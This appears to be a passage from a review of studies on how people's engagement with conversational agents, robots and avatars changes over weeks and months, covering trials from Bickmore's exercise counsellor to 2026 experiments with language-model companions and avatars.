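Bickmore's group then tested whether they could keep people talking to an agent for longer. They recruited adults aged 55 and over for a standing panel, whose members talked to an animated exercise counsellor from home and received a dollar for each day they completed a conversation. Pedometers recorded their steps. Bickmore, Daniel Schulman and Langxuan Yin published two experiments with this panel in 2010.

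One experiment addressed the complaint about repetition by giving 24 people a counsellor that either used the same wording and order of topics every day or varied them. The varied version had five conversation structures, several phrasings for each remark and five background pictures. After an average of about 100 days, the 18 remaining people switched to the other version for another 126 days. The experiment ran far longer than the Laura trial, and because people tried both versions, the comparison depends less on who was in which group.

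People found the varied counsellor less repetitive, talked to it on more days and more often gave the top rating for wanting to continue. But they took an estimated 850 fewer steps a day with it than with the unvarying counsellor. This gap shrank over time because steps declined faster with the unvarying counsellor.

The other experiment gave the counsellor a past, which Laura had lacked. Some of Laura's users had asked for one, but many researchers considered it deceptive for a program to reminisce about a childhood. For about a month, 26 people heard daily stories that the counsellor told either as its own or as a human friend's. The wording was otherwise almost the same. People who heard the stories in the first person enjoyed them more and were more likely to talk to the counsellor on a given day. They did not rate the counsellor as more dishonest, and ratings of dishonesty were low in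 both groups. This measure is limited, since people may not call a character dishonest if they take its stories as fiction.

Enjoyment of the stories fell by 0.035 points a day, or about one point on a five-point scale over the month. The researchers attribute this to the small stock of story fragments. Again, the group whose version was used more walked less. In this experiment, however, each person heard only one version, and with 13 people in each group, those who heard about the friend may have been keener walkers to begin with.

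The researchers suggest that step counts may have been lower because identical feedback helps to form a habit, because daily check-ins work less well when people do more of them, or because an entertaining counsellor is harder to take seriously. The two experiments cannot show which explanation is right, but they do show that frequent use is a poor measure of benefit, since a company that judged the counsellor by daily visits would have chosen the version whose users walked less.

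### Sylvia: patients with lung and heart disease

Laura's users were mostly healthy young adults. The Dutch study *An Embodied Conversational Agent in an eHealth Self-management Intervention* (ter Stal, 2021) followed 11 patients with a median age of 70 who had both chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and chronic heart failure. For about four months they used a tablet app to record symptoms and manage their treatment. Sylvia, a cartoon woman in the corner of the screen, gave reminders, tips and feedback on inhaler use. It blinked and moved its mouth, but its words appeared only as text.

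Patients rated Sylvia from a picture before they had seen the app, and again after three and nine weeks of use. The table shows the median ratings on a seven-point scale, with eight or nine patients in each comparison.

| | Before use | 3 weeks | 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reliability (trustworthiness) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Involvement | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
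| Authority | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Likelihood of following advice | 6 | 3 | 4 |

None of the five ratings of Sylvia's character changed significantly, and ter Stal suggests that first impressions of an agent persist. The medians for friendliness and expertise fit this idea, but the median for reliability rose by two points and then fell back. With so few patients, only a very large and consistent change could have been significant, so these results cannot establish that impressions were stable.

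The patients' stated willingness to follow Sylvia's advice fell from 6 to 3 within three weeks (p = 0.01), even though their ratings of its friendliness stayed at 6. Willingness then partly recovered to 4, and the difference between the first and last ratings was not significant (p = 0.07), so it is unclear whether the drop lasted. The interviews suggest that poor advice was one cause. Sylvia gave wrong feedback about inhaler use, suggested exercise to a patient who had just reported symptoms, and nagged people about tasks before they had a chance to do them. Seven of the nine patients interviewed thought Sylvia had no value. The study measured patients' intentions, not what they did, and had no group that used the app without Sylvia.

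Like the counsellor in the American experiment, Sylvia had a life story, told in seven daily episodes about a husband, a child, a neighbour and a dog. Seven of the 11 patients did not finish the first episode. One patient finished all seven and then clicked on Sylvia 45 more times looking for another. This patient may have been the only one for whom the small talk worked as intended, which an average across all the patients would not show.

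### What later advisers confirm and change

The early trials give reasonable evidence that relational behaviour can make people like an agent more and want to keep it for at least a month, but no evidence that it changes health habits. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review, reports the same pattern in another study, on eating fruit, which lasted more than 28 days. Users in that study preferred the emotional coach but did not change their behaviour.

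Trials of whether an adviser helps at all have had better results. Bickmore's group ran a small trial with 21 older adults, whose average age was 74. Those with an agent walked significantly more than those without, though loneliness and wellbeing did not differ between the groups. A much larger trial compared an animated adviser called Carmen with human peer advisers. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it involved 245 inactive adults aged 50 or over, nearly all of them Latino, who had up to 28 short sessions in a year. Northeastern University's *The new fitness coach might not have a body* reports that weekly walking rose by 154 minutes with Carmen and by 132 minutes with a human adviser. A scripted agent can therefore accompany a lasting change in behaviour, although Laura's results might suggest otherwise. But the trial did not compare Carmen with a less relational version of Carmen, so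 it cannot show whether relational behaviour in particular helped. Good counselling methods and a year of regular appointments could explain the result.

Small samples are a more serious weakness of the early work than dated animation. In *Designing Embodied Conversational Agents to Conduct Longitudinal Health Interviews*, Pfeifer and Bickmore asked 25 people to report their walking either to an animated agent or on a web form. In the first six weeks, reports to the agent matched pedometer readings more closely, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.50. After the groups swapped, the group that had started with the agent was still more accurate, although it was now using the form (0.84 against 0.56). The difference apparently came from the people, not the agent, which a six-week study without the swap would not have shown.

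Language models remove some of the technical limits, since users can write what they like and the replies are not scripted. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month trial that recruited 280 students in Switzerland. For three months, students exercised alone, with another student or with Alex, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alex appeared either as a human in a hoodie marked "AI" or as a cyborg with visible robotic parts. The app then turned off all social features and counted steps for three more months.

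Students rated their bond with Alex at roughly 4.0 to 4.5 out of 7, and their bond with a human partner at 2.5 to 2.7. But the human partners were strangers, and some pairs never exchanged a message, so these ratings do not show that the bond with Alex was as strong as one with a friend. Bond ratings did not differ significantly between the two avatars, which suggests that steady, friendly contact mattered more than a human appearance, although the trial could have missed a small difference.

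As with Laura, the bond did not lead to more exercise. Neither group with Alex walked significantly more than students exercising alone at any stage, and their step counts fell more from their level before the programme. Only 128 students supplied step data for the full six months, so the result is not decisive, but it does not support the idea that the early agents failed to change habits because their dialogue was too primitive.

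Students' reactions to Alex also complicate the finding that people accept an agent's invented life. The language model made up a daily step count for Alex to give students someone to compete with. Some enjoyed the challenge, but others could not take it seriously because Alex did not really walk. People may enjoy hearing about an agent's fictional past and still not accept its made-up exercise as a standard for their own.

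Students still complained of repetitive phrasing and looping replies, so a language model alone does not solve the problem that Laura's users described. More variety may not be enough either. In *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, researchers who used their own stress-management chatbot for four weeks grew frustrated because it showed no sign of using the moods and reflections they had recorded. They wanted it to refer to an earlier conversation or point out a pattern, and seldom wanted it to be more empathic. One of Sylvia's patients had similarly requested that the agent come back the next day and ask whether the patient had read the advice and acted on it.

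## Mitsuku, Pepper and Karotz: interest and expectations after the first weeks

Laura's repetitive lines bothered users partly because people do not expect a conversation partner to repeat itself. A name, a voice or a face can lead users to assume an agent will understand what they mean and remember what they told it. Alipour and colleagues warn that very human-like agents can create unrealistic expectations, and that trust falls when the agent does not meet them. A human-like feature could therefore raise trust on the first day but lower it by the third week.

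The communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed expectancy-violation theory in the 1970s to explain how people react when someone stands unusually close or far away. According to the theory, people notice behaviour that departs from their expectations and judge whether it is better or worse than they expected. Suppose users expect a plain text chatbot to answer four questions out of ten well and a talking avatar to answer eight. If each answers six well, the theory predicts that users will be pleased with the chatbot and disappointed by the avatar.

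Expectations also change with experience. Once users know the avatar answers six questions out of ten, they should expect six, so disappointment should cause a sharp early fall in ratings that then levels off. Boredom with repetition, by contrast, can keep growing. The novelty effect differs from both because it can weaken interest even in a product, human-like or not, that does everything its buyer hoped for. Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023), in *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, cite research finding that owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, were excited by it at first but used it less as they got to know it.

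Three studies followed people's interest in an agent for between three weeks and six months. Each used a single agent, so none can isolate the effect of human-likeness.

### Disappointment within three weeks

Mitsuku was a text chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs, four times by 2018. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University in the Netherlands wanted to know whether people could become friends with it. They described their experiment to van Zundert (2019) in *Interview on chatbots* and published the results in 2021. Over a hundred people, mostly students, chatted with Mitsuku every other day for three weeks, seven conversations in all.

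Participants were pleasantly surprised at first by how funny Mitsuku was and how much it knew, but most were disappointed after a few chats. According to Laban and colleagues, the social processes that Croes and Antheunis measured declined after each conversation, and so did feelings of friendship. People who are getting to know each other usually talk about more personal things over time, but participants did not experience this with Mitsuku.

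Participants complained mostly about Mitsuku's abilities. It repeated itself, barely remembered earlier chats and sometimes gave incomprehensible or inappropriate replies. Participants liked it when the chatbot referred to a previous conversation. Mitsuku also often reminded people that it was a robot, which the researchers thought made friendship harder. These reminders evidently did not lower expectations enough to prevent disappointment. The continuing decline suggests that boredom also contributed, since people who had only overestimated Mitsuku should have adjusted their expectations after two or three conversations.

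The participants were busy young people who had agreed to chat for a study and were not looking for a companion. In *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, researchers interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks and found that relationships formed gradually, though with a lot of variation. Replika was a different product, but its users may also have wanted a relationship more than the Tilburg students did.

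### Six months with a robot rabbit

In the Netherlands, Maartje de Graaf, Somaya Ben Allouch and Jan van Dijk placed 70 Karotz robots in homes for six months, as they describe in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017). Participants could decide how much to use the robot, whereas those in the Mitsuku study had a timetable. Karotz is a 30-centimetre rabbit with movable ears and a light in its belly. It responds to voice commands, reads out the news and weather, plays the radio and gives reminders. The researchers also set it to say random phrases so that it would seem more alive. It was therefore human-like mostly in its voice and behaviour.

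The fullest account of how people's experiences changed comes from interviews with 21 participants, each from a different household. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017), in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, report how many people they interviewed at each stage.

| Time | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before the robot arrived | 21 |
| Day of arrival | 21 |
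| After two weeks | 18 |
| After one month | 17 |
| After two months | 13 |
| After six months | 7 |

Two thirds of the participants had left the study by the last interview. Some of them may have kept using the robot, for example to listen to its radio, so the table does not show exactly how many had stopped. De Graaf and colleagues say that some participants did stop, and they attribute the dropout to a gap between what people had expected and what they got.

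Some participants had expected Karotz to become an important part of their lives, while one student doubted that it would change anything. In the first weeks, several found that some functions did not work. Participants had to use English or German because the robot did not speak Dutch. Many also compared it with a phone or tablet, and the researchers concede that most home robots of the time added little to the devices people already had. From their study of the 70 homes, de Graaf and colleagues conclude that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to attract people at first, and useful to keep them using it.

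By the two-month interview the novelty had completely worn off, but most participants had not yet settled into lasting use. De Graaf and colleagues therefore treat the end of novelty and the start of a habit as separate processes. They cite research in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, ranging from 18 days for drinking a daily glass of water to 254 for doing 50 push-ups after morning coffee. People may be especially likely to abandon an agent when it is no longer exciting and not yet part of a routine. Short studies can miss this period. Researchers have no agreed definition of long-term interaction with robots. *The impact of encouraging utterances*, a six-week study of older adults, cites proposed minimums of five sessions, or of three sessions on consecutive days.

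Most of the seven people who remained after six months said they would miss the robot, and one compared it to a pet. They valued its company more than its usefulness, although one student called it a toy that eventually gets boring. Emotional attachment made up 2% of the experiences coded at two months (roughly 7 mentions by 13 people) and 8% at six months (roughly 16 mentions by 7 people). Because the number of mentions rose even as people left, the loss of less attached participants does not fully explain the increase. However, the researchers adapted their questions to each stage, and the later interviews may have prompted more talk of attachment. Missing a robot is also only one sign of attachment as psychologists define it.

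Dropout is a bigger problem for average ratings. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), the same researchers report that ratings of Karotz fell at first and later rose. They attribute the rise to mere exposure. But suppose five people rate a robot 2 out of 5 and five others rate it 4, for an average of 3. If the first five stop taking part, the average rises to 4 even though nobody changed their mind. A rise in the average among people who stay for six months is therefore weak evidence that users come to like a robot more over time.

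People also abandon robots for reasons that have little to do with the robot. ASCoR (2022), the communication research school at the University of Amsterdam, describes a study of children with a robot at home. Use declined, apparently because of competition from other toys and devices and a lack of motivation, rather than because the novelty had worn off or the robot had disappointed the children. Some people may also keep using a robot without enjoying it. *Mixed-method long-term robot usage*, a study of older adults who had robots at home for between one month and a year, lists guilt among the main influences on use and non-use, along with whether the robot met expectations.

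### Longer answers over ten conversations

Laban and colleagues found the opposite trend with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and hands but a face that does not move. They recruited 40 adults in Britain, and 39 finished the study. Each talked to Pepper over Zoom twice a week for five weeks. Pepper asked three questions in each session, one about the person's day or week and two about a topic such as work, friendships or health. Conversations usually took five to ten minutes.

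Participants' answers roughly doubled in length. In the group that discussed everyday topics, the model-estimated average rose from about 46 words in the first session to 90 in the tenth, and speaking time rose from about 20 seconds to 39. Laban and colleagues shuffled the order of topics for each person, so the increase is not due to easier or more personal topics coming last. Longer answers are not necessarily more intimate, and the researchers did not code how personal the answers were. They counted words and used software to rate how positive the answers were. Participants did report disclosing more.

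Participants' ratings of the robot also rose between the first and last sessions. On a seven-point scale, interaction quality rose by about 0.8 points and friendliness by about half a point. Ratings of its ability to sense and feel rose from about 57 to 74 on a scale from 0 to 100. Pepper had only a small set of stock replies, such as "I see" and "I am sorry to hear that", so people evidently came to attribute more feeling to an agent that was not showing them anything new. But individual differences were much larger than these trends. Session number and type of topic together explained only about 4% of the variation in the length of answers.

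Mood averaged 5.35 out of 7 before a conversation and 5.75 after it, and this increase did not become reliably larger or smaller in later sessions. Loneliness was first measured a week before the first conversation. By the last session, it had fallen by about half a point on a seven-point scale (about 0.4 of a standard deviation). Only one of the 39 participants lived alone, so these results may not apply to isolated people. Stress, measured only in the fifth and tenth sessions, did not change reliably across the whole sample.

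In the study's one randomised comparison, half of the participants got questions about the same topics as the others, but framed around the COVID-19 pandemic, such as how it had changed their work. They reported more loneliness and stress than the others, but the two groups did not differ in the length of their answers or in how they rated Pepper. What an agent talks about may therefore affect people's wellbeing without changing how they see the agent. But with so few participants, one group may have been lonelier from the start.

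### Why the trends differed

Laban and colleagues suggest that people attribute more social qualities to an agent with a body, which could explain why interest in Pepper grew while interest in Mitsuku fell. The Karotz study makes this explanation less convincing, because Karotz also had a body and was in people's living rooms, while Pepper was on a screen. The studies also differed in several other ways.

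| | Mitsuku | Karotz | Pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Text chatbot | Rabbit-shaped robot | Humanoid robot on video |
| Length | Three weeks | Six months | Five weeks |
| Contact | Seven scheduled chats | As much as people wanted | Ten scheduled conversations |
| Who chose the replies | Software | Software | A hidden experimenter |
| Group without the agent | None | None | None |
| Main trend | Interest and friendship fell | Many left, some became attached | Disclosure and ratings rose |

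Limited dialogue cannot be the whole explanation, because Pepper's replies were even more limited than Mitsuku's. The difference may be that Pepper rarely got anything wrong. An experimenter listened to each answer and pressed a button for a suitable response, while participants believed the robot was responding by itself. Mitsuku had to interpret whatever people typed and sometimes failed. A bland reply that fits the moment may put people off less than an ambitious one that makes no sense. The result for Pepper therefore shows how people respond to a robot that gives simple replies but understands speech as well as a person does, which no robot could do at the time.

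The task also made Pepper less likely to disappoint people. Pepper asked the questions, changed the topic each time and needed to remember little beyond the person's name, which it used from the second session on. Participants could talk about their own lives without testing what Pepper knew. Mitsuku, by contrast, was supposed to be able to talk about anything, so people could easily find its limits. Practice may also explain some of the longer answers to Pepper, since participants could have become more comfortable with the format regardless of who or what asked the questions.

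Low expectations could also have raised Pepper's ratings. The researchers deliberately told participants nothing about what Pepper could do, and 92% had no previous experience with robots. If participants expected little, the theory predicts that a robot that seemed to understand them would impress them unusually well. But the surprise should have worn off after a few sessions, so it does not easily explain why ratings kept rising for five weeks.

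Dropout does not explain the rise, as only one of Pepper's 40 participants left. It probably does not explain Mitsuku's decline either, because the most disappointed people would usually leave first, which would raise the average. Pepper's low dropout is weak evidence of its appeal, however, because participants had committed to all ten sessions in advance and got £3 for each, plus a £20 bonus for completing them all. The Karotz study gives a better idea of what people do when they can stop.

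The lack of a control group matters most for wellbeing. Laban and colleagues point out that each participant served as their own control, but the study took place during the pandemic, when loneliness could have changed within five weeks for reasons unrelated to Pepper. Answering personal questions twice a week might also have helped, even if participants had written the answers in a diary. Guingrich and Graziano included a control group and found no overall effect of a companion chatbot on loneliness. *The impact of encouraging utterances* cites a two-week experiment with 296 first-year students in which a chatbot improved loneliness and mood less than another student did.

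### What language models have changed

Language models have largely solved the problem of incomprehensible replies. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) concludes from research on close relationships that chatbots can hold frequent, varied conversations and respond in ways that people find supportive. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in a text exchange designed to create closeness quickly. Participants who believed their partner was human felt closer after emotional conversations when a language model wrote the replies than when a person did. The paper attributes this to the model's greater self-disclosure.

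The model had this advantage only when participants thought it was human, which supports Croes and Antheunis's suspicion that Mitsuku's reminders hindered friendship. The experiment shows that a language model can write like a warm and open partner, but because the replies were written in advance, it did not test whether closeness lasts over several weeks of conversation.

Agents now repeat themselves less, but the students still complained that Alex was repetitive. A newer model can vary its wording more, but users may still notice that it answers every problem with sympathy, a suggestion and a question.

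Forgetting is harder to fix with better writing, because the agent has to store the right details and bring them up at the right time. The Grok companion Ani still lacked a persistent memory in the summer of 2025, and researchers who tested the MINT stress-management chatbot made much the same complaint as Mitsuku's users. Fluent conversation could even make forgetting more disappointing, because someone who spends an hour discussing a sick parent with an articulate companion has more reason than Mitsuku's users had to expect it to remember the next day.

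An agent can also seem like a different one to its user even when its face and voice stay the same. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five older people with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. When the researchers replaced one person's robot with an identical-looking one, the count of days since first activation restarted from zero. This confused the user and made the new robot seem not to be a continuation of the old one, though other participants noticed no difference between models. Software updates can cause similar breaks for many users at once.

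Averages may hide such differences between users. Group-level laboratory studies of relationships with chatbots and studies of individual users have produced contradictory findings, according to the student thesis *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024). The thesis returned to the Tilburg question with a chatbot based on GPT-4, using 11 case studies on the grounds that friendship is too changeable and complex for conventional analyses to describe well.

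## The same AI with and without a body

Pepper and Mitsuku differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what a visible body adds. To isolate that effect, researchers need to keep the AI the same and show the body to only some of its users. For example, two groups could talk to the same language model under the same instructions, with only one group seeing a face. Researchers could then test whether that group trusts the AI more, confides in it more or acts on its suggestions more often, and whether any difference lasts once the face is familiar.

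Experiments of this kind are recent, and many last only one session. The two longer ones described here lasted two weeks and about two months, and in both the researchers added a voice along with the body.

### How a face can change the conversation

The same AI can produce different conversations, a problem Hamada and Gu discuss in presenting Deskmate, their software for adding an avatar to a commercial voice service. Deskmate picks up the speech that a service such as ChatGPT or Grok plays on the user's computer and turns its loudness and rhythm into mouth movements and facial expressions, without analysing what the words mean. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no avatar, a motionless one or one whose mouth moves with the voice.

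Suppose two people tell the same AI about a bad week at work. One sees an attentive face and goes on to mention a divorce, and the AI replies with sympathy. The other sees a blank screen and asks for tips on dealing with a difficult boss, and the AI replies with a list. If the first person feels closer to the AI afterwards, this may be partly because of the face itself and partly because the face led to a more personal conversation.

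The avatar's total effect combines its direct effect with the effect of changing what people talk about. The direct effect is what would remain if the conversations had been identical. In an invented example, an avatar might raise closeness by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, with 0.2 points coming directly from the face and 0.3 from the change in conversation. An ordinary experiment with Deskmate would measure the total effect of 0.5 points.

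Hamada and Gu warn that removing the 0.3 afterwards, by comparing only people who had equally personal conversations, undoes the benefit of random assignment. People who confide in a blank screen are probably more open than average, whereas reserved people may also confide in a face. Comparing the people who confided in each would mix the effect of the face with a difference in personality.

To measure an avatar's direct effect, researchers have to fix the words in advance, for example by playing everyone the same recording and showing a face to half of them. Nobody in such a study has a real conversation, so the result may not apply to companions. The total effect is more useful to someone deciding whether to turn on an avatar, because the avatar may also change their conversations. The effect of those changes could also grow over time. An AI with a memory can ask about a user's divorce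 again a month later, so a small difference in the first conversation may affect many later ones.

Hamada and Gu have not yet tested how people react to Deskmate's avatars. A long study would also have to account for updates. Companies can change a voice service without notice, so participants may be talking to a different AI in the sixth month than in the first.

An experiment on a different kind of agent suggests that presentation does affect what people talk about. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had people talk for seven to ten minutes to an AI simulation of themselves 30 years older. One group typed, another heard a copy of their own voice, and a third also saw an animated, aged version of their own face. A comparison group talked to a neutral voice. All groups used the same language model, Claude 4. In the text version, 52.6% of the content concerned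 careers, while people in the voice and avatar versions reflected more on the meaning of their lives (31.1% and 26.0%). These figures are approximate because the messages were sorted automatically. The voice version showed the shift without an animated face, so speaking aloud may have mattered more than the avatar.

The avatar, voice and text versions did not differ significantly in how much they helped people picture their future selves vividly. Compared with the neutral voice, the avatar increased vividness by 1.08 points, the voice version by 0.88 and the text version by 0.86. However, each group had only 23 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations but not much less. The text and voice groups also saw a still portrait of their aged selves, so the experiment compared a moving face with a still one and cannot show what happens when there is no face at all.

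### A whale, two celebrities and an unnamed woman

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, ran a much larger experiment and measured people again about two months later. They randomly assigned 576 American adults to six groups of 94 to 100 people. Four groups talked aloud about sustainable consumption, each with a different avatar: a beluga whale that described changes in its Arctic home, a likeness of climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Conversations had to last at least five minutes and averaged just under six.

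Before and after the conversation, people chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories: fruit, snacks, shampoo and soap. One product in each pair had less packaging, and the score was the number of times people chose it, from 0 to 4. Nobody bought anything. People also answered six questions about their environmental attitudes on a seven-point scale, and those who had talked to an agent rated how trustworthy it was.

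The table shows how far each group differed from the group with no conversation, adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Trustworthiness is shown as a simple average out of 7, because people without an agent had no agent to rate.

| | Product choice, first day | Product choice, two months | Attitudes, first day | Attitudes, two months | Trustworthiness, first day |
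|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49* | +0.66* | +0.36* | +0.29 | 5.25 |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61* | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.28 | 4.71 |
| Emma Watson | +0.48* | +0.29 | +0.14 | +0.16 | 4.99 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40* | +0.26 | +0.06 | +0.09 | 4.62 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.03 | 4.57 |

The closest test of embodiment is the comparison between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot. Both had an ordinary, anonymous personality, the same topic, similar instructions and the same facts about packaging. The other avatars also had their own styles of persuasion. The whale, for instance, gave first-person testimony in about 55% of the stretches of dialogue the researchers analysed, compared with about 10% for the unnamed woman. If the whale did better than the chatbot, the reason could be its story rather than its body.

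On the first day, people who talked to the unnamed woman chose on average 0.40 more low-packaging products than people who used the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). Their attitudes did not differ reliably from those of chatbot users, and their trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.62 and 4.57 (standard deviation about 1.4). The avatar therefore seems to have changed what people picked without making them trust it more. Haresamudram and colleagues likewise found that neither a body nor a more human voice changed trust. Picking products on a screen is closer to relying on advice than rating trust is, though it is not quite the same.

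The comparison cannot separate the effect of the avatar's face from that of its voice. People with the avatar saw a picture, heard speech and spoke their replies, while chatbot users read and typed. Any of these differences could explain the result. For example, a spoken argument is harder to skim than a written one, and people who say aloud that refills are a good idea may feel more committed to choosing them. The picture may have had no effect, and to find out, the researchers would have needed another group that heard the same voice without seeing anyone.

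The chatbot and the avatars may not have used the same language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, while the speech company ElevenLabs provided the system for the avatars' live conversations. The avatars also appear to have been still pictures, since Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn describe the images on participants' screens as static. If so, their avatar condition resembles Albrecht and colleagues' voice condition, which also combined speech with a still portrait. The two experiments may have produced different results on whether an avatar helps partly because the researchers used the word "avatar" differently.

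The avatars did not need to look human to have an effect. The whale was the only avatar that reliably improved attitudes compared with no conversation, and it had the highest trust rating. Product choice did not differ significantly among the four groups that used avatars. The whale still had a human-like voice and talked about its home in a human-like way, so the result concerns appearance only. People may also mean something different when they call a whale trustworthy than when they call a woman trustworthy.

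There is reason to doubt that any of the avatars would change what people buy. The product task came straight after a conversation about packaging, and people could probably guess which choices the researchers hoped for. People who had no conversation also chose 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, apparently just from repeating the task. None of the avatars made people more willing to donate to a climate cause or share climate information, and support for climate policies did not change.

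### What remained after two months

About half of the participants, 287 people, returned for the two-month measurement. They did the product task before having another conversation, so their scores should show any lasting effect. But participants could have another session with the same agent between the two measurements, and a software fault left usable records of this session for only 142 people. The two-month results therefore reflect more than one conversation for some people, and do not show how long the effect of a single conversation lasts.

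The unnamed woman's advantage over no conversation was now 0.26 products (confidence interval −0.24 to 0.76), and the chatbot's was −0.05. The gap between them was about 0.3, slightly smaller than the 0.4 on the first day. With only about 50 people in each group, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the benefit of the avatar lasted, shrank or disappeared.

Only the whale still had a significant advantage over no conversation, and some participants wrote about feeling for the animal. But the whale group did not score reliably higher than the average of the other three avatar groups (p = 0.056), and a test across all four found no significant difference. The results don't establish that the whale was more memorable than the other avatars, since one result can be significant and another not even when the two barely differ.

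The groups' attitudes did not differ significantly after two months. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn report trust ratings only after the first conversation, so it is unknown whether people came to trust a familiar avatar more or less. People who returned were older and more conscientious on average than those who did not, which limits how far the results apply to others. But similar proportions returned in each group, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whale's result.

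### The same words from a virtual human or a voice

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the effect of the face from that of the voice in *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*. They recruited ten people with training or experience in mental health support, and each played a distressed first-year student in four conversations of five to seven minutes. The AI appeared as a virtual human with facial expressions in two conversations and was only a voice in the other two. Within each pair, one version was a general chatbot and the other followed a structure based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question unhelpful thoughts.

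The voice alone scored slightly higher than the virtual human for trust (7.5 against 7.05 out of 10). It also scored higher for conversation quality (7.5 against 7.0) and for how well the AI addressed the student's concerns (8.15 against 7.2). Wen and colleagues treat these averages as descriptive and do not test whether the differences could be due to chance. The trust gap is nine points in total across 20 pairs of ratings, so a few people with strong opinions could have produced it. The participants were also only pretending to be distressed, and may not have reacted to a face as distressed students would.

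The voice-only version ran on ChatGPT's voice mode and the virtual human on a Soul Machines product. The two versions may have differed in how natural the voice sounded or how quickly it replied, which could matter as much as the face. Deskmate would avoid this problem because it can add an avatar without changing the voice.

The interviews are more informative than the scores. One participant said a friendly face made it easier to talk, but another found the virtual human's negative expressions distressing. Some felt less pressure with the voice alone, and one liked being able to imagine a trusted person behind it. A face may therefore help some people and hinder others, which an average difference close to zero would not show. Older participants seemed less comfortable with the virtual human than younger ones, but this is only a hint because the study had just ten participants.

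### A robot and a chatbot for two weeks of therapy exercises

None of these experiments followed people through daily use. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025) compared a robot with a chatbot over 15 days in the homes of students at the University of Southern California. Fourteen students had the robot and 12 had the chatbot. Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to guide students through exercises in questioning negative thoughts or coping with problems. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional after that.

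The robot, Blossom, has a grey crocheted cover and moves its head slowly up and down while it waits, as if breathing. It read each reply aloud before the text appeared on the screen. Students in both groups typed their answers, which avoids one problem of the avatar experiment, where some people spoke and others typed. But the robot still added a voice, a moving body and a physical object in the room all at once.

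Trained students then read the transcripts and judged each response. They separated facts that participants disclosed about themselves from opinions, judgements and emotions, which researchers consider more important for closeness. They also judged whether the participant was actively engaged in the exercise. The table shows the average percentage of responses rated highly intimate or actively engaged on each participant's first and last day.

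| | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate opinions and feelings, robot | 27% | 42% |
| Intimate opinions and feelings, chatbot | 20% | 12% |
| Active engagement, robot | 84% | 90% |
| Active engagement, chatbot | 79% | 69% |

The trends differed significantly between the groups for disclosure of intimate opinions and feelings (p = 0.01) and for engagement (p = 0.03), but not reliably for disclosure of facts. The gap in intimate disclosure grew from seven percentage points on the first day to 30 on the last, so an experiment with one session would have missed most of it. The results also fit the contrast between Pepper and Mitsuku, but here both agents used the same language model. If the robot had appealed to students only because it was new, their engagement should have fallen as they got used to it, though two weeks may be too short to see this. People with the rabbit robot Karotz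 took up to two months to stop finding it novel.

The evidence is weaker than the diverging lines suggest, because the analysis compares only two days per person. A student who argued with a friend on the last day might disclose far more than usual. The groups also differed significantly in anxiety before the exercises began. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024), a fuller report of the same study, gives average starting scores of 66.4 in the robot group and 46.8 in the chatbot group. By the seventh day, the averages were about 56 and 39. The chatbot users may have disclosed less by the end partly because they had fewer worries to share.

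Disclosing more also does not necessarily make people feel better. The fuller report includes 12 more students who did the exercises on a web form modelled on therapy worksheets, without any agent. Average scores on a psychological distress questionnaire fell from 67.4 to 58.6 with the robot and from 64.1 to 46.3 with the worksheets, while the chatbot group showed no significant change. Students could therefore improve without a robot or even a conversation. The chatbot group had less room to improve because its average started at 53.5, and its estimated change was so imprecise that the chatbot could have helped as much as the robot.

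The robot's results were somewhat better for anxiety measured immediately after an exercise. Anxiety fell significantly on five of the eight compulsory days with the robot, on two with the chatbot and on none with the worksheets. Kian and colleagues suggest that robots may be particularly good at relieving anxiety in the moment. But the robot group was more anxious to begin with, and people who are unusually anxious before a session tend to be less anxious afterwards whatever they do.

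### What companion users expect from a body

People in these experiments had no existing relationship with the AI. A body might affect someone differently if they had confided in a companion for a year before seeing it on their sofa. *If I Can See You* (Chen, Zhan and Jin, 2026) explored this with 17 people recruited from companion forums on Reddit. Twelve described their companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner, and ten had used companions for more than a year.

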